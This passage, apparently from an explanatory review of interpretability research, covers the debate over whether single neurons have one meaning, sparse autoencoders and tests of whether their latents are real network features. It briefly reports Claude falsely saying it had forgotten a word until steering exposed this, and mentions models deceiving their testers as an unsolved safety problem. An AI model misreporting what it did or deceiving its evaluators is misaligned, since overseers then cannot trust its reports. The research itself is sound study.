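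Cammarata admits that the figures depend on his choices, especially on how weak an activation he counts. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool also classified the Titanic neuron as having unrelated jobs, because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. In smaller samples, and considering only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97 per cent. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

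In the toy networks, weak activations were more mixed than strong ones. An auditor who concentrates on strong activations could therefore conclude that a neuron has one meaning even if superposition had produced it.

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the sparse probing study, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks it defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata partly concedes this in the essay, proposing to treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network treats them as similar. That may be a useful way to study neurons, but it also makes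 it easier for a neuron to count as having "one main job".

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, could also play a quite different role when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata is more optimistic. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which every answer narrows down the others, and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. He calls it highly speculative to think that this might be most of what the field needs.

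Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata would presumably accept part of Potts's criticism, because he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Hilton's figure is compatible with the audits, because labelling every neuron would still leave their interactions unexplained.

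Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a good reason to want other people to repeat the audits, though it doesn't make the audits wrong.

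### The companion paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. The paper makes three main claims.

First, few neurons matter at any one time. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that the model can mostly do without weak activations, which directly addresses the worry about them.

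The researchers also claim that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the others. A mode is a group of situations in which the neuron does the same thing. To find these modes, they traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and how later neurons use its output. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

For the third claim, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

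This is much better evidence than the essay offered, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds only to French wine but its description is "France", a model would still nearly always pick the right passage. Passages about French politics would be a better comparison. People also want interpretability partly to anticipate how a model will behave in situations unlike its training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a description that works on ordinary text may not help there.

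*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside check of the first claim, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other model families that don't use a mixture of experts.

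Goodfire's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Its model has an additional expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent, although a more efficient selection needed only 12 per cent. Anyone explaining a single prediction still has to consider a great many neurons, even if each is easy to describe.

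### What neurons add to the output

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce the word "John". It does so for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and for one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of when the neuron becomes active doesn't mention "John".

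Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could pass this test and still serve different purposes in different texts. They also found that answers to factual questions usually depend on many neurons, so a researcher has to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

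Researchers had begun to trace such groups before Cammarata's essay appeared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which the research organisation Transluce first released in November 2025, estimated how much each neuron contributed to an output and kept only the most important ones. When the model had to match a verb to its subject, about 100 neurons were enough to control the answer. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as the step from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

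This is evidence that the model uses these neurons, and it didn't require a sparse autoencoder or any other additional network. The result could hold even if each neuron had different meanings in different contexts. A neuron that helps to identify Texas in one question might do something unrelated in a poem, and the circuit for the question would be just as small.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to imitate a layer of neurons with a longer list of latents, only a few of which are active at once. In the later layers of the models they studied, a substantial share of the active latents closely matched single neurons. Only those latents corresponded stably to something in the original network, while the others varied more between training runs. Some of what researchers had found with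 transcoders was apparently already visible in the neurons.

### How to test for a shared meaning

Cammarata thought of "V shape" after looking at the images that activate the neuron, so the idea needs a separate test. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates his view with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which turn out to be made in Italy. The example shows how a neuron could have a meaning that observers miss, but also how easily a clever observer could invent one. If the neuron detects Italian products, it should respond to Italian shoes but not to German sports cars.

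The same approach works for 4e:55. A researcher would fix the description first. Someone who hasn't seen the neuron's activations would then choose new images, including some for which the rival descriptions lead to different predictions. The activations in this table are invented.

| New image | If it detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars | If it responds to both properties |
|---|---|---|---|
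| Pointed face of a cat | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| V-shaped flame | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Cat curled into a ball | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Snail's shell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows matter most. The pool table and the bullet train are examples of the second kind, and they support the V-shape description. But a few published examples don't show how often the description fails, or whether a cat raises the activation beyond what its outline alone would produce. A researcher could test the latter by making the cat's outline rounder and changing nothing else in the picture.

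The people or models that write the descriptions also need testing. Researchers could secretly combine the top images of two unrelated neurons and ask for their common feature. If the describers often produce a convincing answer, and judges accept it as "one main job", then the same judges' figure of 90 per cent is weak evidence that single neurons have one meaning. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that figure, but had not published it by 28 November.

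Retraining from different random weights would help decide between the two explanations. If networks pack unrelated features together arbitrarily, a retrained network should usually combine cats with something other than cars. If the V shape is the reason, cats and cars should keep ending up on the same neuron, along with flames and pool tables.

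## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, searching one neuron at a time will miss most of them, because each feature corresponds to a direction that mixes many neurons. Since 2023, many researchers have looked for these directions by training a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. They don't specify which features it should find, so it can find features that no designer would have listed.

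Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, trace sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that this work originally used natural images as the data and treated neurons in the brain as the hidden factors behind them. Interpretability researchers instead treat a network's neurons as the data and look for the features behind them.

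### How the method works

The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The steps are:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations x of one layer at each token.
2. Encode x as a much longer list of numbers. Each entry is a latent, and most entries should be zero for any given token.
3. Decode the list by multiplying each latent's value by a direction and adding up the results. This gives a reconstruction, x′.
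4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to make x′ closer to x while keeping the latents' values small.

In formulas, the value of latent i is

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

and the reconstruction is

x′ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Here w_i and b_i are the encoder's adjustable numbers for latent i, d_i is the latent's direction, and c is a fixed offset. Training minimises the average over all tokens of

|x − x′|² + λ Σ f_i

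The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents' values smaller.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the autoencoder has three latents, for bridges, cats and DNA. Their directions form the triangle from the toy model: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each w_i equals d_i, each b_i is −0.2, c is zero and λ is 0.4. At the token "bridge", the activations are (2.0, 0.1). The bridge latent is then ReLU(2.0 − 0.2) = 1.8. The sums for the other two latents are negative, so both latents are 0. The reconstruction is (1.8, 0), which is close to the original activations. The table compares this result with two alternatives.

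| Values of the three latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 2.0, 0, 0 | (2.0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2.06, 0.12, 0 | (2.0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The last row reconstructs the activations perfectly, but only by activating the cat latent on a token unrelated to cats. The penalty makes this the worst of the three options. It also gives 1.8 a better score than 2.0, although 2.0 is more accurate. This side effect, called shrinkage, makes active latents systematically too weak, and Templeton and colleagues believe that it significantly harms the results.

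Once the autoencoder is trained, researchers interpret a latent much as they would a neuron, by reading the texts that activate it and changing its value to see how the network's output changes. Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that they correspond to features in the network, though whether they do is the main question about them.

### Later variants

The TopK autoencoder avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 and no offsets, the bridge latent in the example would be 2.0. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly, instead of trying different values of λ.

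JumpReLU addresses both shrinkage and weak, unreliable activations. It sets a latent's value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the number of active latents can still vary from token to token.

When a sparse autoencoder has a long list of latents, narrow latents can take over cases that a general latent ought to cover. For example, a latent for words that start with "L" might not activate on "London" because London has its own latent. Matryoshka autoencoders address this problem by reconstructing the activations from the first part of the list alone, then from a longer part, and so on, which encourages general latents near the start.

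An ordinary autoencoder only describes the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents also approximate the layer's computation.

### Small language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Hoagy Cunningham and others reasoned that because superposition depends on features being rare, it should be possible to find those features. Their method was to look for a set of directions that can rebuild each token's activations using only a few directions at a time. They applied it to the running list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token, and reported latents that were easy to interpret.

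A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much more detailed study of a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of these is the neuron from the previous section that responds to both academic citations and Korean text. The Anthropic team had first tried to avoid superposition by training models with very few active neurons. This worked, but the neurons still had several meanings.

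They explain why with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly in A but has to guess among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives a lower loss, even though no features overlap.

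Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of its activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the researchers focused on one with 4,096. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. Arabic's share is 98 per cent among strong activations and 25 per cent among the weakest. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part, so studying the neurons would not have revealed an Arabic feature. Setting the latent to zero in Arabic passages made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

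Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically. To see how typical it was, one of them scored the interpretability of a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, so a neuron couldn't score well just because its top examples shared a theme. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that the activations were quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning the rater had no idea what a typical neuron represented.

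This is good evidence that the latents were easier to interpret than the neurons of this model. The only rater was a member of the team, which is a weakness, though the blinding helps. In a second test, the language model Claude wrote a description of each latent or neuron, then used it to predict which words the latent or neuron made more likely. Its predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

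The comparison may not hold for larger models, whose neurons could be easier to interpret. Templeton and colleagues did find latents more interpretable than neurons in a much larger model, but single neurons scored far better in Cammarata's 2026 audits, which used different criteria.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second copy of the small model from different random weights. They trained a separate autoencoder on it and looked for each latent's closest match in the other autoencoder. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons. This supports the hope that another training run would yield the same features, although later researchers found that some latents change even when they retrain only the autoencoder.

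### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the running list halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token.

One latent in the largest list responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The text that activates it most strongly almost always refers to the bridge, while text that activates it more weakly includes references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

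To test whether this latent affects the model's output, the researchers steered the model by holding the latent at ten times its highest normal value. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the small example above, if 1.8 were the bridge latent's highest normal value, the same steering would raise it to 18, adding 16.2 × (1, 0) to the activations.

The experiment is a serious test because the researchers interpreted the latent from texts that activated it, then correctly predicted its effect in a conversation where it was otherwise inactive. However, they set the latent to ten times its maximum activation, which never happens in ordinary use. The result shows that the model can respond to this direction in the expected way, but not how much it relies on the direction at normal strength.

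An ablation tests that more directly. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared the probabilities of "sad" and "happy" as the next word. They then set each active latent to zero in turn. The latents for a wish to be alone and for sadness had the two largest effects. Others, including one for the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be", were more active but had less effect, so the most active latents are not necessarily the ones that most influence an answer.

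### How much the reconstruction loses

If the latents captured everything the model needed, replacing its real activations with the reconstruction would leave its predictions as good as before. Bricken and colleagues tested this by comparing the rise in loss after the replacement with the rise after setting the whole layer to zero. The reconstruction recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution with 4,096 latents and 94.5 per cent with 131,072, the largest number they used.

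*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) showed why such percentages can mislead. The team, then at OpenAI, trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's running list, using 40 billion tokens. It scored 98.2 per cent on a similar measure. But that measure compares the reconstruction with setting the running list to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

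They therefore estimated the computing power needed to train a language model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstructed activations. It was about 10 per cent of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The reconstruction had kept most of the model's basic ability to predict text but lost much of the improvement gained from the other 90 per cent of the computing power.

| | Small model, 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | GPT-4, 2024 |
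|---|---|---|---|
| Activations studied | 512 neurons | Running list, halfway through | Running list, five sixths of the way through |
| Latents | 4,096 in the main list | 34 million in the longest list | 16 million |
| Dead latents | 4% | About 65% | 7% |
| Quality of the reconstruction | 79% of the layer's contribution to the loss | At least 65% of the variance | Loss equal to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power |

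A dead latent is one that never activates in a large sample of text. About 22 million of the 34 million latents for Claude were dead, so there can be far fewer candidate features than latents. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents by giving each latent the same encoding and decoding weights at the start of training, and by training dead latents to help reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. Without such measures, up to 90 per cent of the latents died.

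The error fell steadily as the lists grew, but Gao and colleagues could predict the trend much better if they assumed that some error would always remain. They suggest that the activations may contain noise or other structures that a sum of a few directions can't describe.

### Expected and unexpected latents

Many latents match features that a designer could have listed in advance. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for countries, chemical elements and famous people such as Abraham Lincoln and Rosalind Franklin. Gao and colleagues listed 61 features in advance, such as the language of a text or whether its tone is positive, and searched for the single latent that best predicted each one. Autoencoders with more latents generally did better on this test, although they were not trained for it. Gao and colleagues admit that the test relies on strong assumptions about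 which features a network ought to have.

Other latents would have been hard to predict. In one of the lists of latents that Bricken and colleagues made for their small model, over a hundred respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics. These distinctions help the model predict the next word. In mathematical writing, for example, "the" often comes before words like "denominator".

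The small model also has latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The list of 512 latents has one for base64, while the list of 4,096 has three. One of the three responds mostly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. An observer who didn't think to decode the strings would have wrongly called the latent meaningless.

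In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent became active at a misspelled variable in a program. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It did respond to other programming mistakes, such as division by zero, in several programming languages. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they held it at a strongly negative value and gave the model a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake. These checks are more informative than a list of the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, because each check could have proved a simpler description wrong.

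Templeton and colleagues found another unexpected latent after asking Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although its design makes this impossible. A latent for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Raising it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. The researchers say they might not have thought to look for this feature. Finding it anyway is an advantage of a method that doesn't start from a list of features.

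It is less clear how many latents nobody understands. Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples, leaving 3,636. The median score in the blind test means that at least half of the scored intervals had a clear interpretation, but we can't tell from it how poorly the worst ones scored. When an autoencoder has millions of latents, as those trained on Claude and GPT-4 do, people can examine only a small sample.

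### Missing features

An autoencoder can also lack latents for features that the model evidently has. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the autoencoder with the most latents. The autoencoder may represent the other boroughs with combinations of broader latents instead.

Concepts that people write about more often were much more likely to have their own latent. For elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For an even chance, a concept must therefore appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens if there are 12 million live latents, and a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

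Longer lists also split concepts that have a single latent in shorter ones. A latent for San Francisco in the list of 1 million becomes two in the list of 4 million and eleven in the list of 34 million. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their small model and called it feature splitting. They suspect that there is an ideal set of narrow features, which short lists summarise. If so, longer lists show that set in more detail. But the pattern alone doesn't prove that such a set exists, because splitting could also continue for as long as researchers add latents.

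A complete list of features may also be impractical to compile. Templeton and colleagues think they may have found only a tiny fraction of Claude's features, and that finding all of them with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did. Goodfire's neuron-based approach is attractive partly because finding a model's neurons takes no extra computing power.

### Uses in 2026

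In 2026, researchers still use sparse autoencoders and related methods, but often for narrower purposes than fully explaining a model. Shi and colleagues list monitoring a model for a particular concept, steering its behavior, removing knowledge from it and studying how further training changes it. They conclude that latents are useful for detection and intervention in some settings, despite many documented failures. Researchers have also applied the method beyond language models.

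Transcoders have become important for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Anthropic, for example, has used them to study how Claude does arithmetic. Barez and colleagues also describe crosscoders, which look for features that several layers share, but they consider it unclear whether today's methods can deal with the most serious safety failures, such as a model that deceives its testers.

### What a readable latent establishes

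If a description of a latent correctly predicts which new texts will activate it, the model's activations contain information that separates those texts from others. The match is more than a coincidence in a few top examples, but the description may still be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score, although the latent ignored most other uses of the word. They expect such errors to become more serious as lists of latents grow longer and the latents become more specific.

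A successful ablation or steering experiment also shows that the latent's direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the latent is one of the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

The sparsity penalty can itself create readable latents that don't match the model's own features. Suppose a network stores "red" along the direction (1, 0) and "circle" along (0, 1), and uses them independently. A red circle then has the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder with one latent for each feature needs two active latents, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. With a separate latent for red circles, along (0.71, 0.71), it needs only one active latent, with a value of 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41λ. If the autoencoder has enough latents, training therefore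 favours the separate one.

The network has no separate feature for red circles, even though a person would find "red circle" clear and steering with it would make the network behave as if it had seen one. To discover that the feature is missing, a researcher would have to check whether the network's later layers ever treat a red circle as more than something red and something round.

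## Tests of whether sparse autoencoder features belong to the network

If a sparse autoencoder can contain a readable latent for red circles even when the network has no such feature, we can't infer what a network contains from readable latents alone. Researchers have therefore tested the method itself, for example by running it on untrained networks or by changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights. The results are mostly discouraging, but some of the tests support weaker conclusions than their papers' titles suggest.

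### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything from text. If an autoencoder trained on such a network scores as well as one trained on a real model, the score can't be measuring what the real model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

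- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so that no word looked the same twice

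They then scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each latent based on passages that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether marked words in a set of passages activated the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions were also similar on several measures of reconstruction. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, in which a trained one-layer model scored clearly higher than a random version of the same model.

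One measure did separate the real models from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds only to "papers" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to four different words has H = 1.39. H rose from the early layers to the later ones in trained models but stayed low in random models, because most of their latents responded to only one or a few words. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

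A random network can yield readable latents because its input already contains sparse features. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly absent features, such as which word is present, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. Since z is unchanged, the features are just as rare as before, and only their directions differ. An autoencoder can therefore still find the words, even though the network has done nothing useful with them.

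The best reply is that latents for single words inflate the score. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the first version of the paper, one commenter noted that "activates on this token" is the easiest description to test. Another quoted Anthropic's account of its 2023 experiment with random weights. The experiment produced many latents for single words, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

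Heap and colleagues largely agree. They titled their first version *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but in the title of the revised version they blame the scores. They say that autoencoders may capture much more from trained models than from random ones. For example, a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it, and there is no reason to expect random weights to group these together. However, an average score over 100 latents is little help in estimating how many latents are of this kind.

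### Directions that barely move

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the real language model and instead restricted what the autoencoder could learn. If latents score well because the autoencoder has learned the network's features, one that can't learn those features should score much worse.

They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first kept the latents' directions fixed at random values. The second let each direction move only slightly. The third fixed the encoder's weights, so chance mostly determined which inputs activated each latent, and training could adjust only the threshold and the directions. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The autoencoders had 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active on average.

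| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The probes use the one or five latents that best predict a concept, such as a text's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how well changing latents can make the network place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city. In a separate test, descriptions of latents predicted their activity with 90 per cent accuracy for the ordinary autoencoder and 88 per cent for the one with nearly fixed directions.

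These scores are surprisingly close, partly because the probe uses the best of 73,728 latents, some of which will correlate with almost any concept by chance. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features.

The claim that the restricted versions "match" ordinary ones is too strong. The headline comparison uses whichever restricted version did best on each score, and none of the three matched the ordinary autoencoder on every score. With five latents, the ordinary autoencoder was clearly ahead. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 statistical comparisons for each of several scores, using three training runs per version. The ordinary autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for the probe on one latent and in 20 for editing. With only three runs, a comparison that isn't significant doesn't show that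 two versions are equally good.

The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Ordinary and restricted autoencoders all scored between 0.48 and 0.53 in a later layer of Gemma and in the larger model Llama 3 8B. Because the test barely distinguishes these edits from no edit at all, the scores are weak evidence about the autoencoders.

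The word "barely" also needs care. Similarity between two directions is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The nearly fixed directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their start, which allows a turn of 37 degrees. Suppose a direction starts at r, and the network has a feature f at right angles to it. Training can then move the direction to

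d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with f. The nearly fixed autoencoder can therefore learn a lot about the network, and its encoder is free to learn more.

Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection with a tighter limit of 0.95. The explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probe score only to 0.64. They also found that after 5 per cent of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved, an ordinary autoencoder had already reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86. This suggests that much of the reconstruction doesn't depend on finding the right directions.

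### Artificial data with known features

In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features when those features are known. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features present at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones.

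| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. In the first setting, it explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, where recovery required a cosine above 0.8. In the second setting, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered mainly the most common features.

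The problem was hard because the earlier formula for sparse optimisation, k log(n/k), gives 20 × log(160), or about 102 dimensions apart from constant factors, which is almost exactly the number available. But TopK recovered nearly everything in the first setting, so the activations contained enough information and the other three designs failed to use it. These activations didn't come from a network, so a network can't explain the failures. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where its restricted versions again came close to the ordinary one.

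### Changing only the random seed

A list of the network's own features shouldn't depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Bricken and colleagues had compared autoencoders trained on two separately trained models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made the test easier to pass by using the same model and the same text in the same order, and changing only the starting weights.

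Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that matches the latents in the two lists one-to-one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the latents' directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For two autoencoders with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

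Latents that appeared in many runs tended to have better descriptions, but some that appeared in only one were also easy to describe. For example, one of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, so the description alone would give a reader no reason to doubt the latent.

The effect of the seed depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Longer lists of latents and more latents active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that shorter lists of this kind shared over 90 per cent of their latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction can level off long before the latents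 stabilise. They compared autoencoders trained on less text with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the full version's, but only 2 per cent of the latents had a strict match, compared with 29 per cent at 50 million tokens.

Some of the disagreement may therefore come from too little training. That can't explain all of it, because Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia autoencoders on 8 billion tokens.

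*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers the best reply, reporting that latents which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have less effect and more often respond to rare surface patterns. These unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but groups of them tend to cover the same small region of the activation space in every run.

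An example with three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns latents along the three axes, and another learns these directions in the same space:

| Second run | Cosine with latent 1 | Cosine with latent 2 | Cosine with latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Latent B | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Latent C | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A, B and C are at right angles to each other and span the same space as the axes. But no cosine reaches 0.7, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count all six latents as unmatched. The runs differ only in how they divide the space. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know which part of the activations matters, but most users of sparse autoencoders want to label and steer individual latents, and it doesn't help them do that.

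### Latents made of other latents

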